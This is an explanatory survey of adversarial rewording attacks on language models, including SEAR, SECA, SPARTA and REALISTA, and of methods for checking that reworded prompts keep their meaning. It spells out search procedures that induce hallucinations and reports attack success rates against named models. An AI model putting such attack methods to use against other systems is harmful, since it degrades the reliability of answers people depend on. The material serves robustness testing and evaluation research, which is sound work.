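Surplus, Cui and colleagues' own system, shares evidence among paraphrases of the same question, so it doesn't have to learn about each stored prompt from scratch. Even so, it had less than half as many hits as the fixed threshold on chat prompts and less than a third as many on searches. Avoiding errors may mean losing fewer hits in practice, because the data come from the benchmarks whose labels overstate errors at high similarity. With better labels, the fixed threshold might have come close to the limit, and the two cautious systems might have reused more answers.

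## How can a search find rewordings that keep the question but change the answer?

Someone testing a model for sensitivity to wording needs rewordings that ask the same question but make the model fail. Capable models answer most rewordings correctly, so failures are rare. The tester therefore has to search for rewordings that cause errors, checking during the search that each one still asks the original question.

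### Early searches

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, defined a valid attack as a new text that is semantically equivalent to the original but changes the model's prediction. They used only texts the model had originally got right, so a changed prediction should be an error.

They produced rewordings by translating English sentences into Portuguese and French and back. To score a rewording, they divided its probability under the translation models by the probability of getting the original sentence back. They needed this ratio because when a sentence has many good paraphrases, the probability is split among them, so even a perfect one gets a low probability. Their definition made equivalence a yes-or-no condition, but in practice they applied a threshold to the score. To set the threshold, they asked crowd workers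 which rewordings were equivalent and chose the value that best matched the answers.

Their program also turned successful rewordings into general replacement rules. It rejected any rule that preserved the meaning in fewer than 90% of cases. For example, replacing every "What" with "Which" produces sentences like "Which is he doing?", but replacing it only before a noun usually works. From the remaining rules, the program chose a small set that caused many different errors.

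| Task | Rule | Example of a changed answer | Correct predictions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about images | "What" + noun becomes "Which" + noun | The jet is white, not gray | 3.9% |
| Questions about images | "color" becomes "colour" | The tray is green, not pink | 2.2% |
| Questions about a text | "?" becomes "??" | The Rhine is "more than 1,050,000" long, not 1,230 km | 3% |
| Film reviews | "movie" becomes "film" | A complaint counts as praise | 2% |

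These models are now very old, but the examples show that a changed answer also needs checking, because it may still be correct. Changing "What is" to "What's" in "What is the oncorhynchus also called?" changed the answer from "chum salmon" to "keta". Ribeiro and colleagues present this as an error, although keta is another name for chum salmon.

They also compared their program with crowd workers, who had ten attempts to fool the model on each item. On questions about images, the workers found an equivalent rewording that changed the answer in 34% of cases, and the program in 36%. When people chose the best of the program's suggestions, this rose to 45%. People evidently helped by judging equivalence even when a program did the searching.

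In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) applied the same requirement to systems that output text, such as translators. If an attack changes "The dog is asleep" to "The cat is asleep", the French translation ought to change too. They found that existing attacks often failed to preserve meaning, but that adding constraints preserved more of it while still changing the output greatly. Training on these constrained attacks made the systems more robust without hurting their ordinary performance.

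### SECA as a constrained problem

Liang and colleagues designed SECA, short for "Semantically Equivalent and Coherent Attacks", to find equivalent rewordings that make language models hallucinate. They state the task as an optimisation problem:

maximise log P(y\* | x), subject to Eq(x, x₀) = 1 and x being natural

Here x₀ is the original prompt, x is the rewording, and y\* is a wrong answer chosen in advance. P(y\* | x) is the probability that the target model answers y\* when given x. Taking the logarithm doesn't change which prompt is best, but it makes very small probabilities easier to compare. Eq is 1 if the equivalence checker accepts the rewording and 0 if it doesn't.

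In the algebra example, y\* could be B, the label of the wrong answer 8. The prompt ends with "The correct answer is option:", so the model's next token should be a letter. SECA can read the probability of B directly, without generating a full response for every candidate. It targets the wrong option with the highest probability under the model, since that should be the easiest error to produce.

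A rewording must meet the equivalence condition no matter how often it produces B. A prompt that asks for p in 24 = 3p fails because it changes the question to one whose correct answer is B.

SECA does not separately test whether rewordings read naturally during the search. A language model writes all of them, and Liang and colleagues assumed that its output would read naturally. They checked this afterwards with perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, and the assumption held up well.

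### One round of the search

Each round starts with three candidate prompts, which in the first round are all copies of the original. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small, fast model, proposes three rewordings of each, nine in total. SECA varies the instructions at random to stop the model from repeating itself, asking for a "creative" rephrasing one time and a "nuanced" restatement another.

The target model then scores the nine proposals. SECA discards any that don't make the wrong answer more likely than the best prompt so far does, and a stronger model, GPT-4.1-Mini, compares the rest with the original question. The three highest-scoring prompts among the old candidates and the newly accepted rewordings go on to the next round.

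The table shows part of a first round with invented probabilities. The original prompt gives B a probability of 1%.

| Proposed rewording | Probability of B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which number p satisfies 24 = 2p? | 0.5% | Discarded without an equivalence check |
| Find p, given that twice p is 24. | 4% | Accepted by the checker |
| If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p? | 9% | Accepted by the checker |
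| What is the value of p in 24 = 3p? | 95% | Rejected by the checker |

The next round would start from the doubling prompt, the "twice p" prompt and one copy of the original. A search can last 30 rounds and try up to 270 rewordings. Scoring before checking saves money, because the more expensive model checks only the promising proposals. But those proposals are also the most likely to have changed the question, so the cases it checks are unusually difficult.

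SECA compares every result with the original, so the standard for meaning stays fixed however far the wording moves. If nothing checked the proposals and each had a 5% chance of changing the question, the chance that a chain of rewordings had never changed it would be 60% after ten steps and 21% after 30. Favouring prompts that change the answer would lower these chances further.

SECA limits drift by checking each new rewording against the original prompt, but it can't rule drift out. It doesn't recheck prompts that survive from earlier rounds, so a rewording that changes the question but passes the check once can remain the best prompt until the end of the search. Two people judged a sample of rewordings and rejected some that the checker had accepted.

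The search needs the target's token probabilities but not its internal workings, so it can attack commercial models that reveal these probabilities. One attack takes about two minutes.

### What the experiment found

Liang and colleagues took their questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They kept 347 questions from 16 subjects, and on each question every target model gave the correct option the highest probability. The seven main targets were three Llama models, two Qwen models, GPT-4o-Mini and GPT-4.1-Nano.

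An attack succeeded if the model chose a wrong option and GPT-4.1 judged that the model's explanation was false or misrepresented the prompt. The model generated 30 separate responses to each prompt, and the attack counted as a success if at least one response met both conditions.

On 218 of the questions, the researchers compared SECA with the unchanged prompts and with GCG, the jailbreak method that replaces tokens to make a chosen output more likely.

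| Target model | Original prompt | GCG | SECA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 48.20% | 6.26% | 80.29% |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.52% | 9.86% | 81.24% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.19% | 0.57% | 36.86% |

GCG did worse than leaving the prompt alone. It began by adding a string of gibberish to the question, which made the chosen wrong answer much less likely, and its later changes didn't make up for this. Limited computing power restricted the researchers to 32 replacements at each step, so a larger search might have done better.

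The checker rejected 96% to 98% of GCG's prompts and none of SECA's. SECA's result is weak evidence that it preserves meaning, because the search kept only rewordings that the same checker had already approved. An independent judge would be a better test.

### Why unchanged prompts often fail

Llama-3-8B failed on 64% of the original prompts, even though the researchers had selected questions for which the correct option was the model's most likely answer. It could still fail because, at the experiment's temperature of 1.0, the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it sometimes picks a less likely option.

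Thirty tries turn a small chance of error into a large one. If a model fails with probability q on each try, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − q)³⁰

A failure rate of 2% per try gives a 45% chance of at least one failure in 30 tries. So the high rates for unchanged prompts show that Llama's answers vary from try to try, not that it usually gets these questions wrong. We also can't attribute the whole 81% to rewording, because unchanged prompts often fail too.

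For each subject, Liang and colleagues also report success after a single try. The table gives the simple average across the 16 subjects, so the 30-try figures differ a little from those above.

| Target model | Original, 1 try | SECA, 1 try | Original, 30 tries | SECA, 30 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 4% | 23% | 47% | 81% |
| Llama-3-8B | 7% | 29% | 56% | 83% |
| Llama-2-13B | Under 1% | 6% | 11% | 47% |
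| Qwen-2.5-7B | Under 1% | 17% | 7% | 33% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Under 1% | 13% | 2% | 28% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | Under 1% | 18% | 1% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | Under 1% | 25% | 5% | 35% |

The single-try rates matter more to someone who asks a question once, and they show the effect of rewording more clearly. On a single try, Llama-3-3B failed about five times as often with the reworded prompts, while its 30-try rate less than doubled. In mathematics, Llama-3-8B's single-try rate rose from 8% to 30%, while its 30-try rate fell from 73% to 70%.

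The gap between failure rates after one try and after 30 also helps show whether a rewording causes consistent or occasional errors. GPT-4o-Mini failed on 18% of reworded questions on the first try and only 28% after 30, so many of its errors must have been fairly consistent. Llama-2-13B's failure rate rose from 6% to 47%, which suggests that rewording mostly made occasional mistakes more common.

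GPT-4 was vulnerable despite its size. In a smaller test on about 100 of the questions, its single-try rate rose from about 1% to 29%. Results also varied by subject. With 30 tries, SECA succeeded against GPT-4o-Mini on 46% of the mathematics questions but only 7% of those on international law. Liang and colleagues suggest that rewording does less harm when a question mainly requires recalling a fact than when it requires reasoning.

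These rates don't measure how often an ordinary rewording causes an error, because SECA picks the most harmful of up to 270 rewordings. The researchers could have estimated this by testing equivalent rewordings chosen at random. Using only questions that all seven models answered correctly in their original wording also favours that wording. Some of those correct answers were partly luck, so we would expect models to do somewhat worse on a new wording even if it were no harder.

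The prompt format may also have raised the error rates. It made the models choose an option before explaining it, so they couldn't work through the problem first. All the target models date from 2025 or earlier, and none was a *reasoning model*, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

### Are longer prompts harder to understand?

Liang and colleagues found that SECA's rewordings were longer than the original questions in most subjects. US history, where the originals are already long, was an exception. The rewordings also had a higher ratio of different tokens to total tokens, meaning a more varied vocabulary, in every subject but philosophy.

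The researchers suggest that the extra variation may obscure the question's meaning. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it. SECA's instructions call for rewordings that are "linguistically rich", "sophisticated" or "expressive", so even its unsuccessful proposals are likely to be longer and more varied than the originals. To test whether length and variety cause errors, the researchers would need to compare successful rewordings with unsuccessful ones from the same model. They could also simplify the successful ones and see whether the errors disappear.

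Small changes in meaning may also explain the errors. In the chain of prompts about maize, "What is the wild progenitor of maize?" became "What ancient vegetation is acknowledged as the most significant progenitor of contemporary maize?" The new prompt has 13 words instead of seven, but it also drops "wild" and suggests that maize had several progenitors. If a model failed on it, we couldn't tell whether the length or the altered meaning caused the failure. In an article for the University of Pennsylvania, Liang writes that "slightly longer or more detailed" rewordings were often enough to cause errors, but some of that detail may have changed the question.

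### Searching among embeddings

SECA can test only the wordings that its proposer writes. SPARTA, a method from Zinkovich and colleagues, instead searches among embeddings, where a program can make changes of any size in any direction. It attacks models that mark parts of images. It uses SONAR, an encoder with a *decoder* that turns an embedding back into a sentence.

SPARTA starts at the embedding of the original query and picks random points around it. The decoder turns each point into a sentence, and the target model marks a region of the image in response. SPARTA scores the result by *intersection over union*, which is the area shared by the marked and correct regions divided by the total area they cover. If each region has 100 pixels and they share 50, the score is 50/150, or 0.33.

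A low score counts as a reward for the attack. SPARTA uses reinforcement learning to make points similar to the most rewarding ones more likely in the next round, while limiting how much the distribution can change at each step. It also applies a penalty equal to a constant times the squared distance between the centre of the search and the original embedding.

This penalty is weaker than SECA's equivalence condition because a large enough drop in the target's score can outweigh it. A short distance also doesn't guarantee the same meaning, since adding a negation may barely change a sentence's SONAR embedding. SPARTA checks whether sentences are valid paraphrases only after the search, when it selects the most damaging one that passes.

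Zinkovich and colleagues tested six versions of three image models on up to 300 queries from each of two datasets. They compared SPARTA with three other attacks. An attack succeeded if the reworded query passed the paraphrase checks and lowered the overlap score by at least 10% of its original value. SPARTA had the highest success rate in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Against the 7-billion-parameter version of the model LISA, it succeeded on 42% of the queries from one dataset, compared with 25% for asking a language model to paraphrase the query without searching for damaging wordings.

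The true rates are probably lower, because in the hand-labelled sample only 67% of the pairs that passed the checks were valid paraphrases. If the same proportion applied to SPARTA's successes against LISA, its success rate would fall from 42% to about 28%. Zinkovich and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee valid paraphrases and that some of its sentences sound unnatural. They suggest building the validity check into the search, as SECA does.

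### Successors to SECA

SECA reads the probability of a multiple-choice answer, which appears at a known place in the response. It doesn't work directly on free-form answers or reasoning models. A reasoning model may write any number of tokens before it answers, so the answer is hard to locate. Sharma and colleagues adapted SECA to free-form answers about supplied documents.

*REALISTA* (2026) describes a method that combines SECA's equivalent rewordings with a search among embeddings. For each prompt, the method collects a set of equivalent, natural rewordings and treats each one as a direction in which to move the prompt's embedding. It then searches for the mixture of these directions that is most likely to cause a hallucination. The search can reach prompts outside the initial set while avoiding directions that don't correspond to any valid rewording.

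This method matched or outperformed earlier realistic attacks on open-source models. It also succeeded against large reasoning models that gave free-form answers, where the earlier attacks had failed. Models can therefore be sensitive to wording even when they reason first and write their own answers.

Combining valid rewordings doesn't always produce another valid one. "Which of these drugs is unsafe?" means the same as "Which of these drugs is not safe?" and "Which of these drugs is dangerous?" But taking "not" from one rewording and "dangerous" from the other gives "Which of these drugs is not dangerous?", which means the opposite. Mixing embeddings rather than words could also change the question, so the final prompt still needs to be checked against the original.

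## How do researchers test whether a rewording keeps the original task?

Researchers can ask people whether the task is the same, check whether each prompt entails the other, solve both prompts and compare the answers, or have a language model work through a checklist. These tests can disagree even about a short algebra question, because they detect different kinds of change.

### Asking people

Morris and colleagues advise against asking survey participants how similar two sentences are, because people tend to call sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, offers a ready-made form that asks for this rating, on a scale from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar". A worker using it could honestly rate the 2p and 3p prompts as highly similar.

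Morris and colleagues instead showed workers both texts side by side, highlighted the characters that differed, and asked whether workers agreed that "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning". The highlighting should help most with long prompts, where a reader might miss one changed digit.

Ten workers rated each pair from 1 to 5, and on average only about five of the ten chose the same rating. With this much disagreement, a small panel is unreliable. For example, if individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error is about 0.4 for the average of ten ratings and about 0.85 for the average of two.

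An average can also hide a valid objection. Seven ratings of 5, two of 2 and one of 1 average 4, the minimum that Morris and colleagues propose. That may be good enough for a film review, but when the text is a prompt, the three judges who gave low ratings may be the only ones who noticed a changed condition. It is therefore safer to re-examine any pair that a judge rejects.

Another method is to have people do the task themselves. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) used both methods in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, with 378 participants and nine attacks that swap words in reviews. Eight of the earlier attack papers they list used two to six people.

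In the first part of the survey, participants saw altered and unaltered reviews one at a time and labelled each as positive or negative. Nobody saw two versions of the same review, so they couldn't copy their earlier answer. Their labels matched the original ones for 72% of the altered reviews and 89% of the unaltered ones, so people would have disagreed with about 11% of the labels even without the alterations.

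Later, participants saw altered reviews next to the originals and rated whether they kept the original meaning, from 1 ("No") to 4 ("Yes"). The average was 2.11, close to the option "Somehow". Labelling and rating gave quite different results for some attacks. For TextFooler, 86% of the labels matched, not significantly different from the result for unaltered reviews, but the average rating for meaning was only 2.47. Labelling is the more lenient test, but it is more relevant if the task is to label sentiment.

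Judges also need to know the language and the subject well. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, native speakers rated meaning as less well preserved than people with limited English did, perhaps because the native speakers noticed more of the changes. A judge without medical training might accept "cardiac arrest" as a rewording of "heart attack", although they are different conditions.

Liang and colleagues used two judges with at least an undergraduate-level education in science or engineering, who could consult Google and Wikipedia. That preparation is probably enough for school algebra, but the questions also covered clinical knowledge and international law. Zinkovich and colleagues labelled their own pairs and settled unclear cases by discussion. They knew the task well, but independent judges would have had less reason to favour a particular result.

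### Checking entailment in both directions

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, turned mutual entailment into an automatic test. They wanted to measure how uncertain a model is about its answer, and counting different wordings of the same answer separately makes the model look more uncertain than it is. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. *Entropy*, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, is 0.94 if we count three separate answers and 0.33 if we group the first two.

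Kuhn and colleagues formed the groups using a version of DeBERTa, a fairly small language model, that had been trained on labelled pairs of sentences. It classifies a pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They ran it on pairs of answers in both directions and treated two answers as equivalent only if both results were entailment. They also attached the question to each answer, because "Paris." on its own doesn't entail "The capital of France is Paris."

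Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, also used general-purpose language models to judge entailment. The test can be strict. In one example, they asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave the date as 1 October 1998 while others gave only the year. The full date entails the year, but the year does not entail the full date, so the test put the answers in different groups, although either would satisfy most people. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) found that DeBERTa also rejected pairs of answers because one gave the same information in a different order or added a correct detail.

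The test is harder to apply to longer texts, because two passages may agree on some points and not on others, so Farquhar and colleagues split biographies into single factual claims and tested each separately. A tester could do the same with a long prompt by listing its conditions and checking that each has a counterpart in the rewording.

Some researchers group answers by the distance between their embeddings instead of by entailment, as in *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026). In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), groups based on embeddings matched human groups about as well as groups based on entailment did. This doesn't make embeddings a safe test for adversarial rewordings, because the answers in these studies are ordinary samples from a model, not texts that an attack has selected.

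Entailment models learn from statements, so researchers need to turn prompts into statements before using these models on them. One way is to combine each prompt with the answer to the original. The algebra prompt becomes "The value of p in 24 = 2p is 12", and the doubling prompt becomes "If doubling the value of p results in 24, p is 12". The 3p prompt becomes a false statement, "The value of p in 24 = 3p is 12", which the true statement about 24 = 2p can't entail.

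This works less well for 36 = 3p. "The value of p in 36 = 3p is 12" is always true, and so is the statement about 24 = 2p, so in strict logic each entails the other. A trained model might still reject the pair because the numbers differ, but that result would reflect the wording rather than entailment. The method also needs a known answer, so it doesn't work for open-ended instructions such as "Write a poem about the sea".

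### Solving both prompts

If a prompt has a definite answer, a tester can solve the original and the rewording separately and compare the results. *CombEval* (2026) does this for counting problems. Each problem starts as code in a formal language. A language model takes a plain English version of the problem, rewrites it in the style of a maths competition, and translates the new text back into code. A solver computes the exact answer from that code, and *CombEval* accepts the rewording only if this answer matches the original answer.

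Comparing the answers to the original and reworded problems catches a missing condition if the condition affects the answer. But two different problems can have the same answer. For example, there are ten ways to choose two books from five, and also ten ways to choose three. Changing the numbers would reveal the difference, since with six books the answers are 15 and 20.

A similar check works for the algebra prompt. If we change 24 to 30 in the original and the doubling prompt, both answers become 15. The 36 = 3p prompt contains no 24 to change, which shows that it is a different problem.

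A tester can compare the problems themselves as well as their answers. *FMC* (2025) describes a program that translates competition problems into a formal language and back into English. A language model then compares the result with the original, checking the conditions and the goal separately, because a translation can contain all the right elements but confuse what is given with what the solver must find. Checking the goal separately would also catch a rewording that keeps 24 = 2p but asks for 2p instead of p.

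Even comparing two answers can be difficult. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) lists correct answers that the algebra program SymPy failed to match with the reference answer. In one case, the answers differed only in the order of two symbols and the way the imaginary unit was typed. Such a mistake would make a tester reject a faithful rewording. The researchers used the language model o3 to compare answers instead of SymPy.

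Many prompts have no formal version, so a language model has to solve them. If this solver answers the original and the rewording differently, we can't tell whether the question changed or the solver made a mistake. Mistakes are more likely with adversarial rewordings, which were selected because they cause errors in the target model, and a solver similar to the target may make the same errors.

Thomas and Thomas (2026) combined several of these methods in *FormInv*. They took 103 theorems that the proof checker Lean had verified and had GPT-4o reword each one in up to eight ways. SymPy checked algebraic changes where it could, and an expert reviewed every rewording that replaced a term with its definition. People checked a 20% sample of the simpler wording changes.

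Thomas and Thomas then asked nine models whether each statement was true. They flagged a rewording if at least six models accepted the original theorem but rejected the new version. A typical cause would be a logical error, such as changing "A number is even if it is divisible by 4", which is true, to "A number is even exactly when it is divisible by 4", which is false because 6 is even. They audited 15 rewordings of phrases like "if and only if" and found that 47% were wrong.

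The audit costs less than $10 and can change a benchmark's results. Thomas and Thomas applied a version of the audit that used four models to MathCheck, a published set of maths problems with rewordings, and found errors in four of 129 groups. Removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth.

However, this audit can't distinguish a faulty rewording from a faithful one that confuses most models, which is the kind an adversarial search is meant to find. The audit should therefore send rewordings to a person for review instead of deleting them. It also misses a rewording that turns one true theorem into another, because "true" is still the correct answer.

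### Giving a language model a checklist

Researchers can use an equivalence checker on any kind of prompt, including those with no single correct answer. Liang and colleagues' checker applies all five of their criteria in one call and returns 0 or 1 without an explanation.

A tester could instead make a separate call for each criterion, which would show why a rewording failed but would also give the checker more chances to reject a faithful one. If each of five calls wrongly rejects 5% of faithful rewordings, and the errors are independent, the checker will reject about 23% of them. Repeating a single call and taking a majority vote reduces random errors, but it doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time.

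Liang and colleagues give the checker the correct answer to make its job easier, so it only has to verify that 12 does not solve 24 = 3p. But having the answer could also lead the checker to interpret an ambiguous rewording too charitably, or to accept 36 = 3p because 12 is correct there too. To reduce this risk, the checker could solve the new prompt before receiving the original answer.

Zinkovich and colleagues compared three prompts for having a model judge whether a rewording is valid. The first asked whether two texts were paraphrases, yes or no, and gave no examples. The other two included ten examples and asked for a score from 1 to 5, of which only a 5 counted as valid. One defined all five scores, and the other only 1 and 5. The table shows how two models did with each prompt on the 310 pairs the researchers had labelled, before any other filter.

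| Judging prompt | Qwen3: accepted pairs that were valid | Qwen3: valid pairs accepted | Nemotron: accepted pairs that were valid | Nemotron: valid pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 48% | 96% | 63% | 64% |
| Five scores, all defined | 48% | 99% | 52% | 71% |
| Five scores, two defined | 53% | 95% | 55% | 71% |

Qwen3 was slightly better at rejecting invalid pairs when the prompt defined only two scores than when it defined every score. Zinkovich and colleagues used the two-definition prompt in their main experiments. For Nemotron, the plain yes-or-no prompt gave the highest share of valid pairs, so the best judging prompt for one model may not suit another.

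These percentages come from a deliberately difficult sample. Zinkovich and colleagues drew 210 of the 310 pairs from those scored 5, because most of the mistakes were there. They also included 60 very long paraphrases, because the judges tended to accept riddles.

### Four rewordings compared

The table applies the tests to four rewordings of "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" The last adds an irrelevant fact: "Ann has a new pencil. What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" The verdicts are inferred from each test's rules, not measured.

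| Test | 24 = 3p | 36 = 3p | Doubling | Ann's pencil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judge whether the meaning is preserved | Reject | Reject | Accept | Unclear |
| Mutual entailment, with the answer 12 added | Reject | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Solve both and compare answers | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Change 24 to 30, then solve both | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Liang and colleagues' checklist | Reject | Reject | Accept | Reject |

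In principle, all five tests handle the 3p and doubling prompts correctly, but their results differ on the other two. Answer comparison and strict entailment both accept 36 = 3p.

The pencil prompt is equivalent to the original under the rule that any correct answer to one must correctly answer the other. It fails the entailment test because the original doesn't entail that Ann has a pencil, and it fails the checklist because the checklist forbids new information. People might disagree about it, since the added fact changes the text but not the question. Rejecting such prompts is reasonable in a study of wording alone, because a model that fails on one may have been distracted by the extra fact. In a study of how models handle irrelevant details, it would exclude the prompts the researchers want to test.

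Changing the number gives the right verdict on all four prompts, but this test only works for questions that contain a suitable number. For most prompts, a tester has to combine tests that miss different things, such as an independent solution and a checklist.

### A sound protocol

Judges should compare each final rewording with the original prompt, not with an earlier version from the search. They should see everything the target model receives, including any answer options or documents. Ideally, they should not know whether the target model failed, because that could influence their verdict.

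The test set should contain some pairs whose correct verdict is already known. Morris and colleagues suggest mixing in easy items and discarding the work of people who get them wrong, and the same idea works for an equivalence checker. The known pairs should include both changed questions, such as 24 = 3p, and faithful rewordings, because a checker that rejects everything would get every changed question right.

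Researchers also have to confirm that the planted changes have the intended effect. *FaithformBench* (2026) plants errors in mathematical solutions, but an altered statement can still be true. It therefore tells a language model to recompute the result from scratch, trust neither version, and ignore how similar they look.

Passing a few of these controls is weak evidence that a checker works. A checker that rejects all of 50 planted changes could still accept up to about 6% of such changes in general. Changes that survive a search are probably harder to spot than planted ones, so some controls should be rewordings from earlier searches that a checker accepted and people then rejected.

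The final judge should be one the search never used. Liang and colleagues used GPT-4.1-Mini both during the search and for the final check, so the model was likely to repeat any mistakes it made during the search. A different model would be a better final judge, and qualified people would be better still. However, if researchers keep adjusting the search until its results pass the final check, the final judge has become part of the search.

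Zinkovich and colleagues chose their similarity threshold using the same 310 pairs on which they reported their filters' accuracy, so the reported accuracy is probably somewhat too high. Testing the filters on a separate set of labelled pairs would have given a fairer estimate.

Researchers should publish every accepted pair with the target's responses and the judges' verdicts, so that readers can check disputed cases, such as the Pohang earthquake query that lost the word "initial". Readers can't check these cases from an attack success rate alone. Dyrmishi and colleagues released their altered texts and survey answers.

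## How far can a verdict of "equivalent" be trusted?

During its search, SECA keeps a rewording only if GPT-4.1-Mini judges it equivalent to the original question. If the model wrongly accepts a rewording, a question with a different meaning counts as a valid attack, so SECA's success rates depend on the checker's accuracy. Two research teams have compared their equivalence checkers with people, and in both cases the people rejected some pairs that the checker had accepted.

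### SECA's checker against two people

Liang and colleagues asked two people to judge a sample of prompt pairs. In the table, *precision* is the share of the checker's accepted pairs that the person also accepted. *Recall* is the share of the person's accepted pairs that the checker also accepted.

| Measure | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the checker | 86.5% | 80.8% |
| Precision | 0.774 | 0.677 |
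| Recall | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.735 | 0.629 |

The checker never rejected a pair that either person accepted, so its only errors were accepting pairs it should have rejected. Person A rejected about 23% of the pairs the checker accepted, and person B rejected about 32%.

*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement after allowing for chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level. The checker and person A would have agreed on about 49.3% of the pairs by chance, so kappa is (0.865 − 0.493) / (1 − 0.493), or 0.735. Liang and colleagues fairly describe the agreement as reasonably strong. But kappa doesn't distinguish between rejecting a faithful rewording, which loses a valid attack, and accepting a changed question, which can create a false attack.

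Liang and colleagues don't report the sample size, but their figures fit a sample of 52 pairs. The checker would have accepted 31 of them, of which person A would have confirmed 24 and person B 21. Larger samples in the same proportions would fit too. With only 31 accepted pairs, the true precision could be anywhere from about 50% to 89% because of sampling error alone. The share that both people confirmed would be between 45% and 68%, depending on how much their rejections overlapped.

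They also don't explain how they drew the sample. It can't have consisted only of finished SECA attacks, because the checker had approved all of those but rejected about 40% of the sample. The rejected pairs might be discarded proposals from the search or gibberish from GCG, the rival attack. Gibberish is easy to reject, so including it would raise kappa without affecting precision. The accepted pairs might also be ordinary proposals, so precision could differ for finished attacks.

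### Why SECA's reported error is zero

Liang and colleagues report a "semantic equivalence error" of 0.00 for SECA's prompts, which is the share that GPT-4.1-Mini rejects. But the same model had already approved each of these rewordings during the search. If the search finds no acceptable rewording that makes the wrong answer more likely, SECA returns the original prompt, which GPT-4.1-Mini also accepts.

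The measure therefore can't detect the checker's mistakes. Scoring the accepted pairs in the human sample by the human verdicts instead would give an error of 0.23 or 0.32.

GCG's error of 0.96 to 0.98 is more informative, because GCG's search didn't use the checker. The checker's rejections of GCG's prompts are probably mostly correct, since it rejected nothing that either person accepted. The comparison is good evidence that GCG fails to preserve the question, but it doesn't show that SECA preserves it.

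*PTEB* (2025) describes one way to reduce this problem. The researchers used Gemma 3 27B both to write paraphrases and to rate their similarity to the originals. Three other models, including one that had played no earlier part in the study, then rated the paraphrases and confirmed the high scores. The ratings measure similarity on a scale from 0 to 5, so they don't establish equivalence, but the same procedure would work with a yes-or-no question about equivalence.

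### Correcting the success rate

The human verdicts allow a rough correction. With 30 tries per question, SECA succeeded against Qwen-2.5-7B on 36.86% of questions, compared with 10.19% for unchanged prompts. If only 67.7% to 77.4% of those successes were valid, the corrected rate would be about 25% to 29%:

36.86% × 0.677 ≈ 25%

36.86% × 0.774 ≈ 29%

This assumes that invalid rewordings are as common among SECA's successes as among the accepted pairs in the sample. The table shows the same correction for the other two models in that experiment.

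| Target model | Unchanged prompts | SECA, reported | SECA, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 48.2% | 80.3% | 54–62% |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.5% | 81.2% | 55–63% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.2% | 36.9% | 25–29% |

For Llama-3-8B, the correction removes SECA's whole advantage. But it makes the rates too low for models that often fail on unchanged prompts, because it counts every question with an invalid rewording as one the model gets right. If we replaced the invalid rewordings with the original prompts, the rates would be about 76% to 77% for Llama-3-8B and 28% to 31% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

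In other respects the correction may be too mild, because invalid rewordings could be more common among successes than in the sample. The search tends to favour rewordings that change the question, and it gives the checker many chances to make a mistake. In the human sample, the checker accepted 25% of the pairs that person A rejected. If a search submitted ten such rewordings and each had an independent 25% chance of acceptance, at least one would pass 94% of the time.

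If changed questions produced successes three times as often as equivalent ones, the corrected rate for Qwen-2.5-7B would be about 15% to 20%, still above the 10.19% for unchanged prompts. About 72% of the successes would have to be invalid for the rate to fall to that level. SECA therefore probably still has an advantage on this model after accounting for the checker's errors, though its size is uncertain.

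For an attack to succeed, GPT-4.1 must also find fault with the model's explanation, which gives some further protection. It judges the explanation against the reworded prompt, so if the question has become 24 = 3p and the model correctly explains that p is 8, the attack should fail. This second judge also makes mistakes. When it reported a false or misleading response, one of the human judges agreed 90% of the time. A model can also make a real error on a question whose meaning has changed, which wouldn't show that the model is sensitive to wording.

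Some apparently successful attacks are the similarity check's fault. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, gives an example in which "Two men are sitting down" became "Two women are standing down". The classifier was judging whether the sentence followed from a description of two seated men, and it correctly changed its verdict. The similarity check wrongly accepted the two sentences as equivalent, so an ordinary attack would have counted the changed verdict as the classifier's error.

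Morris attacked the checkers directly by replacing at least three words with their opposites while keeping the similarity score high. Ordinary synonym attacks on classifiers succeeded more than twice as often. This suggests that most of their apparent successes could be genuine, but the comparison is indirect because the two figures come from separate attacks. Changing one word, rather than three, can also be enough to change a question's meaning. The checkers were also similarity measures, not language models with a list of criteria.

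### When people disagree with each other

Sharma and colleagues validated their checker, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, on 150 examples drawn at random from different models, attacks and datasets. Two people applied the same written criteria as the checker.

| Measure | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.815 | 0.893 |
| Recall | 0.880 | 0.806 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.680 | 0.639 |

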